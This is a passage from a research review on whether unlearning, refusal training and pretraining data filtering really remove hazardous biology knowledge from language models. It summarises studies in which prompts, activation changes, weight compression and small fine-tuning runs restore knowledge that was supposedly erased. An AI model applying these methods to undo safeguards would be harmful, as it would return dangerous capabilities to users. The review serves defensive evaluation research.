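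The closest experiment to a direct comparison is in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). One adaptive attack had a 100% success rate against circuit breaking on HarmBench, and another had success rates from 71% to more than 90% against four trained filters. But the filters were tested against prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that an AI system processes), and Nasr and colleagues warn against using these numbers to compare the defences.

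Two studies tested defences on Llama-3.1-8B, with PAIR or a close copy of it as the attack and a HarmBench classifier as the judge. In Zhang, Yang and colleagues' ripple-effect experiment, the attack success rate was 15% for Safe Unlearning and 7% for circuit breaking, compared with 11.7% for the layered defence in the other study. Circuit breaking also refused the fewest of XSTest's harmless prompts. However, the attack success rates without a defence were 80% and 47.7% respectively, and the studies used different requests, so the ranking could easily change in a shared test. The layered defence also relies on the model checking itself, so it is a poor stand-in for a purpose-built classifier.

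A proper test would need new measurements as well as new experiments. WMDP's one-letter answers can't test an output filter, and many HarmBench requests need no special knowledge, so they can't show what unlearning adds. The judge also has to be independent of the filter. Wang, Hughes and colleagues had people mark the answers because a developer who uses the judge as the filter gets a perfect score automatically. Open-ended questions on hazardous subjects, marked by people and with the same limit on attempts against each defence, would avoid all three problems, but they would cost far more than the automated tests that most of these studies used.

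## Stress tests of whether the knowledge is still in the model

When a model stops giving an answer, the knowledge behind it may be erased or only hidden. Erased knowledge can't be recovered without teaching it to the model again. Hidden knowledge remains in the weights, and someone can bring it out by changing the prompt, the activations or the weights. The argument for unlearning over refusal training depends on erasure, because refusal training also leaves hidden knowledge behind. Researchers test for hidden knowledge by trying to recover the missing answers. Success shows that the knowledge was still there, provided that the test didn't supply it. Failure is much weaker evidence that the knowledge was erased, because a stronger test might have worked.

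### Recovering answers from a 7B model

In 2024, Łucki and colleagues, at ETH Zurich and Princeton, compared two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, with refusal training by DPO on Zephyr-7B, a small open model now long out of date. They used the RMU model its developers had released and trained the other two themselves, adding a retain term to NPO. They trained the DPO model to refuse questions on the unlearned subjects instead of harmful requests in general, so that all three methods had the same target.

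The original model answered 64.4% of the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP correctly. Accuracy fell to 29.9% after unlearning with RMU, 29.5% after unlearning with NPO and 27.9% after refusal training with DPO. Guessing would give 25%. Refusal training produced the lowest score of the three, so a score near chance doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

A simple calculation shows how much of the lost accuracy a test restores:

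$$\text{share restored} = \frac{A_{\text{test}} - A_{\text{protected}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{protected}}}$$

$A$ is accuracy on the biology questions. Prompts alone raised RMU's accuracy from 29.9% to 53.9%, restoring (53.9 − 29.9) / (64.4 − 29.9), or 70%, of its lost accuracy. The same calculation gives 58% for DPO and 47% for NPO. The table shows accuracy in percent under each kind of test, with the share restored in brackets.

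| Test | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Prompts only | 53.9 (70%) | 46.0 (47%) | 49.0 (58%) |
| Reading answers from inner layers | 31.8 (6%) | 38.6 (26%) | 48.2 (56%) |
| Changing activations | 64.7 (101%) | 45.1 (45%) | 50.7 (62%) |
| Removing a few selected weights | 54.0 (70%) | 40.4 (31%) | 50.4 (62%) |
| Fine-tuning on 5 forget-set examples | 62.4 (94%) | 47.4 (51%) | 57.3 (81%) |
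| Fine-tuning on 10 retain-set examples | 61.6 (92%) | 52.7 (66%) | 57.0 (80%) |

RMU, the method designed for this benchmark, was easier to undo with prompts than refusal training was. NPO resisted prompting slightly better than DPO, but the difference in accuracy was only three points. With 1,273 questions, each figure has a sampling error of about 1.4 points, so the difference could easily be chance.

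Unlearning did do better than DPO when researchers decoded provisional answers from the model's activations partway through its layers. In the original model, the correct answers were readable by layer 19. They were still partly readable after DPO, with an accuracy of 48.2% in the paper's table and 56% in its text. After RMU, accuracy stayed close to chance in every layer. DPO therefore seems to block an answer that the model has already computed, while RMU disrupts the computation earlier.

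Changing the activations brought the RMU model's accuracy back to 64.7%, slightly above the original model's. The weights did not change during that test, so they must still have held the knowledge. A developer who had only read the inner layers would have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone.

Fine-tuning on 10 examples from the retain set undid much of the protection in all three models, and with 1,000 examples they fully recovered the hazardous knowledge. Łucki and colleagues describe the 10 examples as unrelated to that knowledge, although the retain set covers neighbouring subjects such as general biology.

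NPO was the hardest method to reverse in every test except reading the inner layers, and Łucki and colleagues see signs of deeper unlearning in it. But NPO also lowered MMLU accuracy from 58.1% to 52.1%, while RMU lowered it only to 57.1%, so general damage to the model may explain part of NPO's resistance. DPO lowered accuracy further, to 49.7%, and was still easier to undo, which suggests that damage isn't the whole explanation.

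These percentages probably overstate how much useful help an attacker would get. The test records which of four letters the model rates most likely, and the prompts that restored the most accuracy did not always leave the model able to hold a conversation. Other prompts made RMU's model conversational again, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident. Similarly, in *Probing Knowledge Recovery in Unlearned Models*, fine-tuning on school mathematics problems raised WMDP accuracy for five of six unlearning methods, but only 40% to 47% of the recovered answers looked genuine when the researchers read them. The rest had contradictory reasoning or were degenerate text.

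That limits the practical danger, but the claim that the knowledge was erased still fails. A model with no relevant knowledge couldn't choose the right letter 54% of the time on more than a thousand four-option questions.

### Recovered knowledge or new knowledge

One objection to fine-tuning tests is that they may teach the model the knowledge they are meant to detect. Feng, Xu and colleagues argue in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some evaluations add substantial new information to the model, and that this undermines claims that unlearning is shallow.

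The objection is strongest when a test retrains the model on the whole forget set. It is much weaker against the Zephyr results, because 10 passages can't contain the answers to most of 1,273 questions. MMLU accuracy also changed little in that test, so a general improvement doesn't explain the recovery. Tests that change the model's activations give it no text to learn from.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to address this problem. The test uses facts that are independent of one another, so knowing some doesn't help in guessing the rest. After a model has unlearned all of them, the tester fine-tunes it on some and asks about the others.

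Suppose there are 100 facts that a model was meant to unlearn, each with a four-option question, and the tester trains the model on 80 of them. If unlearning erased all 100, the model should get about 5 of the remaining 20 questions right by guessing. If it gets 15 right, it must have kept some of those 20 facts, because the training didn't include them. Roger explains in *The Case for Unlearning That Removes Information from LLM Weights* that the fine-tuning should make the model "try" to answer. The test therefore distinguishes a model that still has the facts but withholds them from one that no longer has them.

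Che and colleagues list this study among those that used a small amount of fine-tuning to bring out suppressed abilities. The method suits isolated facts better than a connected subject like virology, where a model that relearns some of the subject may be able to work out more of it.

Another way to answer the objection is to run the same test on a model that never had the knowledge. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui et al., 2025) did this with image-recognition models. After further training, models treated with a wide variety of unlearning methods regained accuracy on the forgotten examples, while a model trained from scratch without those examples stayed at 50%. The further training therefore wasn't enough to teach the missing material, so the unlearned models must have kept something that helped them. How far unlearning had moved a model's weights from their original values also predicted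 how well the model would resist relearning.

Compression also provides evidence that knowledge can remain in a model after unlearning. Developers often compress a model by storing each weight with fewer digits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. With 4-bit compression, each weight can take only 16 values. *Reversing Unlearning with Compression Techniques* reports that, in experiments on Llama-2-7B, this step restored a substantial fraction of the material that the model had supposedly forgotten.

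The original paper, *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), explains that unlearning methods change the weights very little in order to preserve general ability, and rounding can cancel such small changes. If the permitted values are 0.1 apart and unlearning moves a weight from 0.42 to 0.44, the compressed model stores 0.4 either way. Rounding can't add the contents of a book to a model, so this recovery is hard to attribute to new information. It also requires no attacker, since a developer could test the full model, find that it no longer produced the material, and then release a compressed copy that did.

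### Eight unlearning methods under prompts and tampering

Che and colleagues ran a much larger comparison in 2025. They used eight methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearn hazardous biology, and saved eight versions from each training run. Adding one public model brought the total to 65 unlearned models. They tested each with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering.

The table shows the best version from each of five methods. WMDP biology and MMLU scores are percent accuracy, and MT-Bench scores are out of 10. ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) is another unlearning method, gradient difference is gradient ascent with a retain term, and TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance) is designed to survive tampering.

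| Method | WMDP biology | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70 | 75 | 71 | 64 | 7.8 |
| Circuit breaking | 26 | 28 | 66 | 61 | 7.6 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 59 | 6.8 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 59 | 7.6 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 52 | 1.3 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 54 | 1.2 |

Prompts raised the circuit-breaking model's accuracy by only two points, but tampering raised it by 40, restoring about 91% of the accuracy it had lost. The three methods not in the table followed the same pattern, with gains of 1 to 7 points under prompts and 32 to 36 under tampering.

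The fine-tuning attacks all used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, and a single step on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Some of these attacks trained on biology papers, so they could in principle have taught the models new information, but one step is unlikely to have taught them much.

TAR was the exception. Its accuracy never rose above 36%, but its MT-Bench score fell from 7.8 to 1.2 because the model struggled to write fluently. Che and colleagues capture this trade-off with an unlearning score:

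$$S = \frac{\text{fall in WMDP accuracy} - \text{fall in general ability}}{\text{original WMDP accuracy} - 0.25}$$

All quantities run from 0 to 1. General ability is a weighted average of MT-Bench (half) and MMLU and AGIEval, another test built from exam questions (a quarter each). Circuit breaking lowered WMDP accuracy by 0.44 and general ability by 0.01, so its score was (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45, or 0.96. TAR lowered WMDP accuracy by 0.42 but general ability by 0.38, so its score was only 0.09. A model that can barely write a coherent paragraph is of little use to legitimate users as well as attackers.

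Prompts restored 18% of RMU's lost accuracy here, compared with 70% in the Zephyr study. Differences in the base models and the RMU training may explain some of the gap. But Łucki and colleagues had also adapted their prompts to unlearning methods, after earlier work found the standard version of the attack ineffective against RMU. Circuit breaking may therefore have risen only two points partly because the prompts weren't designed to defeat it. One reason to suspect this is that Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attack succeeded every time against circuit breaking on HarmBench.

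Che and colleagues also tested nine chat models from other developers, each either the standard Llama-3-8B-Instruct or a model built from it. Eight were trained to refuse harmful requests, and the ninth was trained to comply with every request. Tampering worked against all eight refusal-trained models too.

Those results can't be ranked alongside the unlearning results because the measures were different. The unlearned models were tested for accuracy on multiple-choice biology questions, while the chat models were scored with StrongREJECT, an automated grader that rates how far a written answer complies with a harmful request. A 40-point rise in biology accuracy can't be converted into a compliance score. The attacks also used different material, mostly biology questions and papers for the unlearned models and examples of compliance with harmful requests for the chat models. Circuit breaking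 appears in both sets, but as two different models with different training. The study shows that tampering defeats both kinds of defence, but not which one it defeats more easily. The Zephyr experiment remains the better comparison on that point because it used one base model, one subject and one measure.

### Good forgetting scores and leaked answers

You don't always have to tamper with a model to show that its forgetting score is misleading. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft used only prompts. They taught Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct about TOFU's 200 invented authors, then had it forget two of them, who were the subject of 40 questions.

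They compared NPO, RMU, SimNPO (a simplified version of NPO) and AltPO, which penalises the true answer while rewarding a plausible false one. They first measured forget quality, which compares a model's behaviour on the forgotten questions with that of a model that never saw those authors. A score near 1 means the two are hard to tell apart. They then had another language model write eight types of adversarial prompt and revise those that failed. The last three columns show the percentage of answers that leaked the forgotten facts.

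| Method | Forget quality | Average leakage | Lowest prompt type | Highest prompt type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8 | 47.5 | 87.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7 | 50.0 | 85.0 |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3 | 70.0 | 95.0 |

The model leaked 87.5% of the time before unlearning, so the four methods reduced leakage by only 3 to 15 percentage points. The model trained with SimNPO had an almost perfect forget quality score but still leaked in about three-quarters of the tests. In one case, it gave word for word the birthplace of an author it was supposed to have forgotten.

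However, the true leakage rate may be well below these figures. An automated judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed, and Gupta and colleagues counted anything above 0.2 as a leak. When one of them checked ten answers by hand without seeing the scores, that person's verdicts matched the judge's on seven. In one disagreement, the judge gave 0.739 to an answer that said an author's parents were an architect and a journalist, when the correct answer was a florist and a game developer. Another answer revealed the forgotten fact but scored 0.190, just below the threshold.

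Gupta and colleagues also cite a strong correlation (0.924) between the judge's scores and ROUGE-L, a measure of shared wording. This is weak support for the judge, because a sentence with the wrong two occupations shares most of its words with the correct one. A judge that relied heavily on wording would produce the same correlation.

The simplest prompts, which asked the question almost directly, drew leaks 77.5% to 82.5% of the time, so the high average doesn't depend on clever prompting. Either the models hadn't forgotten much, or the judge counted too many answers as leaks. Questions translated into seven other languages drew leaks only 2.95% of the time, but Gupta and colleagues scored those answers by shared wording, with a higher threshold, so the two rates aren't comparable.

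A leakage rate for a model that had never seen the two authors would help to settle this, but the study doesn't include one. Separate work suggests that such a model could appear to leak if leakage is measured by similarity of wording. In *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, Cong, Song and colleagues (2026) ran two kinds of jailbreak on the same TOFU split. A model trained without the forgotten authors had average ROUGE-L scores of 0.41 and 0.43, compared with 0.51 and 0.53 for the original model. The jailbreaks included some true facts about the author, which may have helped the model guess, but much of the overlap clearly came from ordinary phrasing.

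The model was also small, with 3 billion weights, and TOFU's invented authors are a poor stand-in for hazardous knowledge that a model learns in its original training. The results are good evidence that forget quality is a poor guide to leakage, but much weaker evidence of how often a large model would reveal hazardous knowledge.

### Newer methods that resist prompts

Some newer methods do much better against prompts. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) trains a model to be uncertain about the forget set, but stops raising the uncertainty on each token once it reaches 70% of the maximum. Before every forgetting step, the method repairs any damage to performance on the retain set.

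In tests of BLADE on a version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights, two jailbreak prompts succeeded between 2.2% and 2.6% of the time, depending on how many TOFU authors the model had to forget. When the model had to forget the two authors that Gupta and colleagues used, the rates were 2.5% for BLADE, 22.5% for NPO, 26.3% for RMU and 50.0% for SimNPO. Optimised prompts, tested on 25 questions, recovered at most two answers from BLADE.

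BLADE's figures for the older methods are far below those in Gupta and colleagues' study, even though the forgotten facts were the same. BLADE's tests used a smaller model and two fixed prompts, and counted an attack as successful only if ROUGE-L exceeded 0.5. Gupta and colleagues let the attacker revise failed prompts and used a much lower threshold for a leak. A method that scored 2.5% in BLADE's tests could score considerably higher in theirs.

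Despite its low scores, BLADE also doesn't behave like a model that never learned the facts. On ordinary questions about the two forgotten authors, a model trained without them had a ROUGE-L score of 0.41, while BLADE's was 0.04. The model trained without them writes fluent wrong answers that share some words with the right ones, whereas BLADE sometimes produces strings that aren't language. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues consider such output preferable to a plausible falsehood when the information is sensitive, but to an investigator it is a sign that the model still recognises the forgotten subject.

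BLADE's design leaves little doubt that the knowledge is still in the model, because it puts all its changes in small add-on modules called adapters and leaves the original weights frozen. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues list this as an advantage, since switching the adapters off restores the original model. Anyone who obtained the weights with the adapters still separate could do the same. The researchers also retrained the model on the forget set, after which a combined score for forgetting and usefulness fell by an average of 69%, but that test can't distinguish hidden knowledge from relearned knowledge.

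EASE, the method Cong and colleagues propose, also leaves the main model unchanged. It runs two small helper models alongside the main one. The first represents the forgotten material and its neighbours, and EASE subtracts its predictions from the main model's. The second represents only the neighbouring material that should be kept, and EASE adds its predictions back.

Under the two jailbreaks, EASE's answers scored 0.24 and 0.25 on ROUGE-L, the lowest of any method compared and well below those of the model that had never seen the facts. SimNPO scored 0.544 under one of them, slightly above the original model's 0.529. Cong and colleagues state that they do not claim EASE removes information from the weights, so EASE is closer to a filter than to unlearning.

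BLADE and EASE therefore resist prompts well even though an intact copy of the original model remains underneath, so even strong resistance to prompts isn't evidence of erasure. Both results come from a benchmark about invented authors. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues note that BLADE has not been tried on a whole field such as unsafe biology, where the material to forget may be much harder to separate from what should be kept.

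### Attackers who have only a chat window

Defenders of unlearning can reply that most attackers never access the model's weights. RMU's developers assumed such an attacker. For a company whose users have only a chat window, the relevant figure for circuit breaking is 28%, not 66%.

This is a good reply about the immediate risk. It also weakens part of the Zephyr evidence, because Łucki and colleagues needed access to the weights to find their prompts. The finished prompts were ordinary text and worked on many questions, but an attacker with only a chat window couldn't have run the same search. Gupta and colleagues' attacker needed only the model's replies, though their leakage figures are less reliable.

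Che and colleagues argue that tampering tests are useful even for models that outsiders can't tamper with. Nobody can try every possible prompt, so a test with known prompts shows only the least that an attacker could achieve. Tampering may give a more cautious estimate. On 64 of the 65 unlearned models, the better of two types of fine-tuning attack recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute then ran an attack that the researchers designing the defences hadn't seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65.

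Models that lost their protection after harmless fine-tuning, or after the removal of some weights, also tended to be more vulnerable to prompt attacks. The researchers used four tests to predict each model's worst result under prompt attacks. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual results when they used only prompt tests, and 0.83 when they included tampering tests. The improvement is modest, and the pattern may not hold elsewhere because the 65 models were mostly snapshots from eight training runs on a single base model.

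A cautious estimate can be too high to guide a decision. Against circuit breaking, tampering reached 66% and automated prompts reached 28%, and the true risk from a determined user could lie anywhere between them. Skilled human attackers might get further than the automated prompts did, but measuring how much further would require separate tests.

The chat-only reply weakens the case for unlearning, however, because refusal training and filters are equally safe from tampering in that setting. Unlearning is then preferable only if it has a lower attack success rate or does less harm to legitimate users. In the Zephyr study, prompts restored less of the lost accuracy for NPO than for DPO, but more for RMU than for DPO, so the results give no general reason to prefer unlearning.

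The reply also doesn't cover every model behind a chat window. Compression or a customer's fine-tuning may change the weights after unlearning, so the provider would have to test the version that people use. Once a developer publishes the weights, the reply no longer applies, because anyone with modest resources could then tamper with the model as these tests did.

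## Models trained without the dangerous material

Tampering can restore only knowledge that is still in the weights, so a published model would be safest if it had never learned the dangerous material. Filtering the pretraining data comes closest to this, since it leaves little for an attacker to restore, but it requires a new training run. Filtered models are also a useful comparison for unlearning because they show how a model behaves when most of the knowledge really is absent.

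### Removing the documents

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the fullest test of this idea in *Deep Ignorance*, a study from the non-profit research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed in which documents the researchers had removed from the training data.

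The filtering pipeline starts with a keyword list. A language model extracted key terms from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set, and a program searched all the training documents for those terms. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of them and were kept without further checks. A small classifier checked the rest and removed those that looked hazardous. Because it had so few documents to check, the classifier used only 0.83% of the computing needed to train the model.

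The "strong filter" skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword list caught, which was 8.42% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase on higher-quality text. The "weak filter" did the same in the main phase but used the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 4.96%. O'Brien and colleagues found no apparent loss of general ability with either filter on tests of common sense, reading and academic subjects outside biology.

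They also found a flaw in WMDP that affects every study using it. Always choosing the longest answer gives an accuracy of 46% on the biology questions, far above chance. They therefore dropped the questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. They also ran a version that scores each answer separately, so a model can't compare the options. The scores of 54% to 65% that Łucki and colleagues recovered after RMU are too high to be explained by choosing the longest answer, but a recovered score in the 30s or low 40s may reflect test-taking skill more than knowledge of biology.

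### Prompts and fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which they applied to the unfiltered model with and without extra training against disturbed activations. The two methods defended about equally well against prompt-based attacks. Circuit breaking gave lower biology scores on multiple-choice questions and under few-shot prompts, which include worked examples. Filtering gave lower scores, close to chance, when each answer was scored separately, and it did better on average against an automated search attack.

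Fine-tuning on dangerous text produced a much larger difference. The researchers trained each model on WMDP's biology forget set for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models remained substantially resistant and lasted more than ten times as long as models with circuit breaking. Most of the unlearned models in Che and colleagues' experiments lost their protection within 16 steps.

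Fine-tuning on harmless text gives the clearest evidence that the filtered models lacked the dangerous knowledge. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text, which contains little of what the researchers had removed, quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged.

One result fits this account less well. When the researchers tampered with the filtered models' activations, multiple-choice scores rose surprisingly far, but scores on separately judged answers did not. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack worked through general tricks for multiple-choice tests. Their explanation is plausible given the 46% result, but it remains a guess.

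Ten thousand steps is also not much work for a capable attacker. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) use the same result to estimate that undoing the safeguard with one such fine-tuning run would cost about $50 in computing, if the attacker already had suitable text.

That condition may be the real obstacle. WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues argue that dangerous material would be harder to collect than WMDP's fairly harmless substitute. They acknowledge that nobody knows how good the text would have to be. Filtering therefore seems to protect better when the missing knowledge is harder to obtain.

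### Text supplied by the user

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. To measure this, O'Brien and colleagues generated 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The models answered them once from memory and once with the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well with the abstract, much like the unfiltered one. This seriously limits the protection that data filtering gives any model with a search tool, because the model can fetch the missing text itself.

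How much this helps an attacker is debatable. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can give a model a search tool could also search without the model. But a model may explain a technical paper to someone who couldn't follow it alone, and that help should become more valuable as models get better at reasoning about unfamiliar text.

Circuit breaking worked better here because it disrupts the processing of dangerous text wherever the text comes from. Models with circuit breaking often failed to answer even when the answer was in the prompt. Adding it to a filtered model therefore made up for the main weakness of filtering, and also made the model more resistant to few-shot prompts and to tampering with activations. But no model withstood fine-tuning followed by a prompt containing the dangerous text. In models with both defences, the fine-tuning removed the circuit breaking and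 the prompt then supplied the material that filtering had kept out.

In a post on the forum LessWrong, O'Brien argues that data filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight models and worries that companies treat it as a robust solution. A provider that keeps its weights private could even benefit from the weakness by serving everyone the filtered model and giving only approved users access to a database of the missing material.

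O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the model false biology, rather than only withholding the real material. They had another language model rewrite the forget set with errors and mixed the result into the final phase of training. This did not convincingly improve on filtering, and it often raised the biology scores of filtered models. They suspect the false documents still made the model familiar enough with the subject to exploit shortcuts in the test.

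### Finer filtering and larger models

Data filtering depends on correctly identifying the text to remove. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tested several classifiers at Anthropic for finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their chosen filter lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on other tests. They describe this as a 33% reduction because it removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points above chance. The unfiltered model scored so close to chance that the experiment couldn't have shown a large effect. Chen and colleagues left for later work the effects of fine-tuning the model or supplying it with relevant text.

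In their comparison of classifiers, a large prompted model was the best at sorting synthetic test documents into harmful and harmless. But when they used it as a second check on documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, a language model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on WMDP than one trained with no filtering. A classifier's accuracy on sample documents is therefore a poor substitute for training a model and testing what it has learned.

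Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. Their models, with up to 1.8 billion weights, were too small to learn much dangerous knowledge, so they used medicine as a harmless stand-in. A small classifier marked the medical tokens, and the researchers replaced them with a placeholder. The largest model then predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered model also scored near chance on two medical exams, while its results outside biology and medicine barely changed.

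The advantage was smaller against fine-tuning. The token-filtered model needed 13 times as many tokens as an RMU model to match the unfiltered model on medical text, but the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many. Filtering doesn't always beat unlearning by as wide a margin as *Deep Ignorance* reports.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with unlearning during training in *DETER*. They removed the 20% of the training text with the most medical content. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. Gradient ascent often wrecks a finished model, but here it caused little general damage, perhaps because ordinary training repaired the damage from each ascent step before the next. The table shows how many thousand tokens of medical papers an attacker needed to make each model predict such papers as well as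 the unfiltered model.

| Method | 113M weights | 224M | 521M | 1,030M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 130 | 120 | 120 | 100 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 170 | 170 | 160 | 150 |
| Token filtering | 160 | 180 | 180 | 230 |
| Document filtering with suppression (DETER) | 390 | 470 | 1,580 | 2,090 |

RMU added little to filtering at any size, while suppression during training multiplied the attacker's work by three in the smallest model and by 20 in the largest. Even so, attacking the largest model took only 2.09 million tokens, a trivial amount equal to roughly 0.01% of the about 20 billion it had trained on. In a longer attack, the suppressed model lost its advantage over token filtering on medical questions but kept its advantage over document filtering.

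These totals are far below the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, probably because the attacker had an easier target. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their style and vocabulary, but answering WMDP questions requires particular facts. The models were also smaller, and medicine is so broad that they must have learned some of it from the remaining text.

Results from biology models suggest that filtering removes more capability as models grow. Maiwald and colleagues trained models to predict protein sequences, much as language models predict words, and left viral proteins out of the training data. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. Undoing the filter cost more for larger models, but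 still less than $80 of computing at 3 billion weights. Most of the missing sequences are public, so an attacker wouldn't face the shortage of data that may protect *Deep Ignorance*'s models.

### Distilling an unlearned model

Filtering requires a developer to label a huge amount of text and then train a new model on what remains. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) looked for a less demanding way to get a similar result from a model that already has the dangerous knowledge. They used distillation, in which a "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher".

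In their first experiment, they trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model until its outputs almost exactly matched the English-only model's in both languages. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster. A randomly initialized model trained to match the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The bilingual model had unlearned Korean under the output-based definition that Liu and colleagues proposed, but its weights still held much of what it needed for the language, which its outputs didn't show.

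The same approach works with an ordinary unlearned model as the teacher. The student learns to behave like the teacher, but doesn't inherit the weights that hold the hidden knowledge. To save computing, Lee and colleagues also damaged the unlearned model's own weights and used the result as the student:

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its size and $\alpha$ sets how much of each original weight to discard. With $\alpha = 0.6$, each weight keeps 40% of its value before the noise is added. A higher $\alpha$ makes the knowledge harder to relearn, but the student needs more training to recover its other abilities. At the strongest setting, this method (UNDO) matched the robustness of perfect data filtering with 60% to 80% of the compute, and required labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

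Those results come from small models that unlearned Korean or multiplication and division, which are easy to separate from the rest of the training data. The test on WMDP was less convincing. UNDO made Gemma-2-2B, an existing model from Google, relearn the hazardous material more slowly, but lowered its MMLU score by 4.88% on average. Other methods offered a similar balance of robustness and general ability. Lee and colleagues blame the short distillation, which used text equal to only 0.015% of the original training data. They may be right, but a full test would take much more computation.

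### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Another approach lets the model learn the dangerous material, but only in weights that the developer can later delete. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a version to cope with labelling mistakes. They note that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* could catch 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. A developer who relies on such a classifier must either discard a lot of useful text or let some dangerous text through.

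Their method, SGTM, reserves a small share of the network's weights for the dangerous subject. Text labelled hazardous can change only the reserved weights, and text labelled safe trains the model to work without them. Unlabelled text can change any weight. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The researchers found that unlabelled text on the dangerous subject mostly changed the reserved weights anyway, because the model had already begun to store the subject there.

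In a test with English and Spanish stories, researchers left up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabelled. The rest of the network learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 0.5% to 2% of that unlabelled text. If a data filter had missed the same stories, the model would have learned from all of them.

Shilov and colleagues also used SGTM to remove biology from a 254-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia. An attacker needed 92 million tokens of fine-tuning to restore the lost performance, compared with 13 million after RMU and 85 to 92 million after data filtering, so SGTM gave about the same protection as filtering. It slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 6%, and Shilov and colleagues expect that, like filtering, it won't protect against an attacker who supplies the missing information in the prompt.

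Removable weights also let a developer give different users different versions of a model. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave an 800-million-weight model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting any combination of the four gives 16 versions from one training run, so a vetted laboratory could use a version with virology while the public uses one without it. Li and colleagues had proposed much the same division of users for unlearning, but with two separate models.

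Deleting a module from the GRAM model removed a subject almost as thoroughly as filtering that subject out of the training data, and GRAM resisted hostile fine-tuning about as well as a filtered model. A model that had unlearned the subjects after training regained them almost completely under such fine-tuning. When half the labels were missing, GRAM removed more than filtering did. GRAM also removed about as much as filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion weights. The gap between each model and its unfiltered counterpart on the removed subjects widened with size, but larger models were still better at those subjects than smaller ones.

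Roland and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text. They did not measure whether the models could help with a dangerous task. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the research as preliminary and says that none of the company's production models use it.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses the largest models in this line of work. It starts with finished mixture-of-experts models rather than training from scratch. In these models, each layer contains many small networks ("experts") and sends each token to a few of them. The paper's method, REX, adds new experts and trains only those on hazardous text. The original experts train on general text without the new ones, so the hazardous knowledge they hold should fade. The developer then deletes the new experts and uses a light round of RMU to remove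 any hazardous knowledge that remains.

Deleting the experts from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B lowered its WMDP biology accuracy by 48.4 points and changed its MMLU score by less than 3. After 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, biology accuracy rose from 44.1% to 78.3% with RMU, close to the original model's 83.2%. With REX, it rose only from 32.4% to 42.8%, which is below the score a model can get by always choosing the longest answer.

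However, Jin and colleagues put the hazardous experts back before that fine-tuning and deleted them again afterwards. The experts could therefore absorb hazardous knowledge during the training, and deleting them would remove it. That suits a developer who wants to keep improving a model before release. Someone who downloads the public version doesn't have those experts to reattach, so the result is weak evidence about hostile fine-tuning.

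### Harms that need no rare knowledge

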